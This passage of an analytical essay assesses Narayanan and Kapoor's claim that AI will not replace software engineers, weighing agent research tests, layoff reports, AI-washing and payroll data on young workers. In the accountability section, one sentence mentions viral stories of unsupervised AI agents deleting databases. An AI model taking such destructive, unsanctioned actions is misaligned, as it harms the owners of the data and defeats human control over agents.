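Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people move to higher-level decisions. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so the decision no longer gives any of them an advantage. People then compete on harder decisions, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. Their argument explains why there will always be more decisions to make, but not why people must make them or why the harder decisions would occupy as many people as the easier ones did.

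They expect people to make them because AI is much better at tasks where a test can establish success than at open-ended ones, where someone has to judge what counts as a good answer. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called this gap a "growing chasm".

They rely partly on a test by CRUX, a project that gives agents long, messy tasks and has Narayanan on its core team. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent worked on one paper's questions, with six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and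 finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When criticized, they mostly added caveats to their existing findings.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, which could influence their research. The models also date from mid-2026. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a later benchmark with newer models, suggests a similar conclusion. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, but strict scores for whole papers were almost all zero across the nine agents tested. Nearly all the submissions lacked required files or records, so some of these failures may reflect missing paperwork more than poor scientific judgment.

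The mathematics results of autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan's views. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Proofs are checkable, so this fits his prediction about where AI would advance. But in July he had called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task" and said language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of science. Finding a proof like this takes creativity, even though a computer can check the result. The distinction between checkable and open-ended tasks still holds, but much more creative work is checkable than he suggested. People still chose the problem, which gives some support to the idea that deciding will be automated last.

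METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, also found progress on both checkable and open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported that public models succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. For employment, how good AI becomes at open-ended tasks matters more than the gap between its performance on the two kinds, because AI could become good enough at open-ended tasks to replace people even while that gap keeps growing.

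In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described moving about 535,000 lines of code into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The old program already specified what the new one had to do, so the agents could skip most of the deciding, and comparing the new program with the old one made checking easier. The project supports the claim that AI compresses execution, and suggests that it can also compress part of delivery when a reliable standard already exists. It also shows that supervision may need very few people.

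### Accountability as a choice

Narayanan and Kapoor write that even if the technical barriers to automation disappeared, societies could keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. Liability law and industry-specific rules already do some of this, and governments could strengthen them.

Critics answer that paying people to stay in control costs too much, and that competition will push those people out. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that stories of unsupervised agents deleting databases go viral because such carelessness is unusual. They concede that nobody has good data on whether this carelessness is becoming more common in high-stakes work.

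SWE-chat provides a little evidence that people have given up writing code faster than they have given up supervising it. The share of sessions in which agents wrote more than 99 percent of the saved code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to more than half in recent months. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions "vibe coding" based on who wrote the code, not on whether anyone reviewed it. Users in these sessions corrected their agents about as often as users in other sessions did.

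In the same data, the median session cost $0.92 in AI use per 100 lines of saved code when people and agents wrote it together, and $2.71 when agents wrote nearly everything. This favors collaboration, but the figures leave out the developer's pay. An employer would pay the extra $1.79 to save an hour of an engineer's time, provided the code was good enough, so competition may still favor fewer people.

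Narayanan predicts that AI will keep compressing execution, and that in more fields narrow technical jobs will lose ground to jobs with responsibility for the whole result. He recommends that people refuse to hand control to AI, for example by not letting it run companies or take over the peer review of research. He expects delivery to remain human, based partly on a forecast about AI's weaknesses and partly on a hope that governments and professions will take his advice. He told the keynote audience that this future was "not guaranteed".

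A legal requirement for accountability may also protect fewer jobs than it seems to. If the law only requires a named person to approve the result, one engineer could sign off on work that once took ten. To preserve more jobs, the law would have to require that person to understand and check the work, which takes time.

### Supervising and evaluating AI

Narayanan expects this checking to become a large part of people's work. He thinks software engineers already resemble the crane operator of his keynote, and he expects many other professions to follow. The comparison suggests that people will stay in charge, but fewer of them may be needed, because one operator with a crane can lift what would otherwise take a whole crew.

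Supervising AI agents can be demanding, at least for now. The developer Simon Willison has said that supervising coding agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning, and Narayanan and Kapoor report similar experiences. If one person can watch only a few agents for a few hours a day, companies will need many supervisors. More reliable agents would need less watching, so companies would need fewer supervisors.

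The work of evaluating AI might grow as AI improves. Narayanan argues that whenever a general-purpose model improves, someone has to find out how well it works in law, journalism and every other setting where people want to use it. He calls evaluation "very resistant to automation" because it includes deciding which properties an AI system ought to have. He has raised the idea that about half the papers at a machine learning conference should be about evaluation.

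His team's experiment suggests that some of this work will be easier to automate than the rest. The CRUX agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that human experts later raised. The agents had this competent criticism for most of the six days but couldn't make good use of it.

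## Layoffs, slower hiring and the forecast of mass unemployment

Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. People use the phrase "AI job loss" for at least five different things, only one of which is a company replacing workers with AI, so these figures may be weaker evidence than they seem against Narayanan's argument that automating tasks need not eliminate jobs.

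A company may lay people off because AI now does their work, or because its executives expect AI to do it soon. It may keep its current staff and hire fewer new people. Its customers may use AI instead of its product, leaving less work for its employees. Or, if it sells AI, it may cut older departments to expand its AI department.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's technical questions, as companies that laid off workers because AI reduced demand for their products. They compare these layoffs to the case of telegraph operators, who lost their jobs because people stopped needing telegrams. Elevator operators, by contrast, lost their jobs to automatic controls, while people kept riding elevators.

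The distinction between an obsolete job and an automated one is unclear in Chegg's case, because chatbots also answer homework questions. Students arguably replaced Chegg with AI, even if Chegg didn't replace its staff with it. The distinction still matters for Narayanan's argument, because the decide-execute-deliver model explains only why a job might be hard to automate, and even a job that is impossible to automate could disappear if nobody wants the product.

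Narayanan and Kapoor give IBM and SAP as examples of companies that sell AI, and describe their layoffs as ordinary restructuring, in which a company moves positions from older functions to its fastest-growing product line. That is a fair description of the company, but the people in the older functions may not get the new positions.

### AI washing

In their June 2026 essay on software engineers, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best-known stories of AI-driven layoffs in software are mostly AI washing, or blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. They discuss three companies.

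In February 2026 Block, which makes the payment apps Cash App and Square, announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made "smaller and flatter teams" possible. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She quit after turning down an offer of a 75 percent raise if she stayed.

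Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, mainly cited AI, which he said generated 65 percent of the company's new code. An activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the lost jobs were in its augmented reality division, across various roles. If AI had been replacing people, the cuts should have fallen on programmers across the company.

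Intuit announced 3,000 job cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists linked the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said "none of it had to do with AI".

The evidence about Snap is the most persuasive because it covers which jobs the company cut, not only what people said about the cuts. Block could have hired too many people and also found AI useful. Intuit isn't really a case of a company blaming AI, since its chief executive denied the connection. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that denial but reject what Dorsey and Spiegel said. They have other evidence against Dorsey's and Spiegel's claims, but executives can also have reasons to play AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor say they found the same pattern in every such story they examined, but they don't say how many they examined.

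One claimed case of direct replacement comes from outside software. According to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026), a nurses' union says that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of AI. Even if the union is right, 12 layoffs are too few to show much about the economy, but such cases would count against Narayanan's view if they became common.

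Surveys suggest that AI washing goes well beyond software. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing money problems. Some of these managers may have been exaggerating AI's role rather than inventing it. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that nine times out of ten, companies preparing AI layoffs had no mature AI application ready to do the work.

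In another survey, of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent had made smaller ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take the gap as a sign that executives have fallen for misleading stories about AI.

They may be right about the executives, but a worker whose job is cut in anticipation of AI is still out of work. Such layoffs also complicate Narayanan's forecast. In his four-stage account, big changes to jobs have to wait for firms to reorganize, which takes decades, but an executive who expects AI to replace people can lay them off this quarter. If the expectation proves wrong, Narayanan will have been right about the technology, and the company may have to hire again, though not necessarily the same people.

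New York's layoff notices appear to offer firmer evidence. Since March 2025 the state has asked companies filing notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" was a cause, and then to name the technology. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, and none ticked the box. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had ticked it. Its layoffs affected 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices, or about 0.2 percent.

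Nationally, AI accounted for 21 percent of announced job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Giella cites. The two figures cover different periods and places, but a hundredfold gap is still surprising. Both depend on what employers say, and employers may cite AI to please investors but avoid mentioning it on a government form, where it may attract unwelcome attention. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may be under-reporting, though they know of no specific reason to think so. Their own survey evidence that employers adjust their explanations to suit the audience seems like a reason. The gap is good evidence that employers' explanations are unreliable, but it doesn't show whether they tell the truth to investors or to the government.

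Better disclosure may help. California passed a law in September 2026 that requires companies to disclose more when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York legislators have passed a broader bill, which would make private employers report how AI is affecting their workforce. The governor had not signed it when the New York State Senate published *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* in late August 2026.

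Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even perfect layoff records would miss a lot. Layoffs are expensive, damage morale and remove the people who know how to use AI well in the company's business. A company can instead wait for people to leave and not replace them, which they say achieves the same result in a few years. For example, if 10 percent of a company's staff leave each year and none are replaced, the company will be about 27 percent smaller after three years. So the scarcity of genuine AI layoffs is only mildly reassuring, and hiring is a better place to look for AI's effect on jobs.

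### Software jobs

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) looked for an effect of AI on employment among coders, where they thought it should appear first. They defined coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, a group that makes up about 3.7 percent of American workers. Data from a monthly household survey showed that the number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 1 percent a year afterwards.

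Some of that slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce as the industries grew or shrank. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was already growing about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than this benchmark. Afterwards, its annual growth fell a further 3.2 points behind.

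Narayanan and Kapoor describe the benchmark as a world without AI, but that description is too generous because the benchmark removes only changes that affect a whole industry. Anything else that made employers want fewer coders, including a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive, would look the same as an effect of AI. The estimate is also somewhat sensitive to how coders are defined. When Crane and Soto made their definition a quarter narrower or broader, nearly all the results stayed in the same direction, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

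Over three years, the slowdown adds up to roughly 500,000 coding jobs. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as the number of jobs AI has eliminated, because many of the people affected would have found other work, and higher productivity could create jobs elsewhere. They also can't distinguish companies that need fewer coders from companies that have stopped hiring because they expect to need fewer.

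The study supports the first half of Narayanan and Kapoor's title, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, since coder employment is still growing. It gives less support to their hope that cheaper software will increase demand for engineers. Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run, once businesses have had time to develop new products. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some of the growth may be missing because people are starting their own businesses, which they say the study can't capture, but they don't estimate how many.

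### Entry-level hiring

The evidence hardest to reconcile with Narayanan's view concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, then compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations. They found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell 16 percent relative to the less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected everyone at a firm. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

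In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data through June. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore at about 89 percent of its starting level, which is 19 percent lower than the 110 percent it would have reached if it had kept pace. This 19 percent is the revised version's headline figure. The earlier figure was 16 percent, but the difference doesn't mean the decline grew, because the revised version uses a simpler measure.

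| Payroll data through | Relative decline, with controls for each firm | Shortfall on the simpler measure |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | – | 19% |

The gap therefore widened by 4 points in 11 months on the simpler measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would affect hiring rather than layoffs.

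It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates with firm-level controls, the kind that produced the 16 percent, now depend more on how they set up the analysis. Controlling for education matters even more. In their main regression, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. When they controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points and was only weakly significant. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people get from college, in which case controlling for education hides part of its effect. The gap is also larger in the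 ADP data than in national surveys.

Other results make AI a more plausible cause. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates don't explain well a fall concentrated among beginners. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist their work.

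The timing suggests that AI did not cause the whole decline since 2022. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks these results monthly, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls, and earlier losses probably had other causes. Crane and Soto, using different data, also found that the gap in coder employment widened significantly only in mid-2024.

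The decline isn't limited to software, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that most other professions should be better protected. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The dashboard also shows noticeable declines among customer service representatives up to age 30. Customer service may be an exception, because much of the work follows scripts and involves few difficult decisions, but it is a large occupation where many people start their careers.

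More encouragingly, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had left school and whose highest degree was a bachelor's. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the previous four summers and found no significant rise relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. Official unemployment statistics leave out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently. Including them raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but that broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

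These findings are compatible with the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu count graduates without jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs in particular occupations. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a shop adds to the shortfall in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed work offset most of the loss, leaving total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds about 2 percent below its 2022 level. Comparing 2026 with the previous four summers also detects a sudden jump better than a slow decline already under way.

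### Has mass unemployment begun?

Nothing in the data through late 2026 looks like mass unemployment. In the firms Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, total employment grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4 percent of the sample's jobs at the start, so a serious problem for them would barely change the total. According to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Brynjolfsson said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he expected AI to affect entry-level jobs.

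Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reached a similar conclusion in July, despite the forecast of heavy white-collar losses from his chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reported that McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June and had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. However, his comparison misses people who never get a first job in a field such as programming, because they aren't counted as unemployed programmers.

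The autumn figures are mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4 percent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month of weak hiring is little evidence of AI's effect. Announced job cuts rose 71 percent from October, to 75,321, and companies attributed 28 percent of them to AI, as Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report*. Employers citing AI now include insurers and consumer product makers as well as technology companies.

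Announced job cuts in the first eleven months of the year were 41 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI's share of those cuts rose from about 5 to 21 percent. If AI were causing a wave of layoffs on top of the usual ones, the total should have gone up. Narayanan can reasonably count this in his favor, although layoffs for other reasons may have fallen faster than AI layoffs rose.

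None of this justifies the word "won't" in the title of the software essay. There is good evidence that AI had not replaced software engineers by mid-2026, but the claim that it never will is a forecast, which depends on people continuing to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful in the essay itself, where they write that there will "likely" be more software engineers in the future. If "won't" means only that the profession will survive, the prediction is fairly safe. But the profession could survive with far fewer people, and employment data from 2026 can't rule that out for 2036.

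### Total demand and individual careers

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that many people in a profession can fare badly even when the profession as a whole is healthy. They expect AI to change how companies produce software so much that some engineers will gain and others will lose, depending on their seniority, location, type of employer and how fast they adapt. They also leave open whether current engineers will fill the profession's future jobs.

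They promised a second essay on this subject, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026, doesn't include it. This leaves a large gap in the argument, because total demand offers limited comfort to someone choosing a degree or paying a mortgage.

Payroll data already support them on seniority. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen sharply since late 2022. It has fallen modestly for those up to their mid-thirties and grown for older developers. In the same sample, 43.8 percent of women work in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 32.4 percent of men.

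Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but complements what they learn through practice. This is close to Narayanan's own view that unwritten professional knowledge is hard to automate, and it would explain why experienced workers have done better. But people acquire that knowledge in junior jobs. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, they may eventually run short of the experienced engineers whom Narayanan expects to supervise AI. That would give them a reason to train beginners again, but probably too late for many people who graduated in the meantime.
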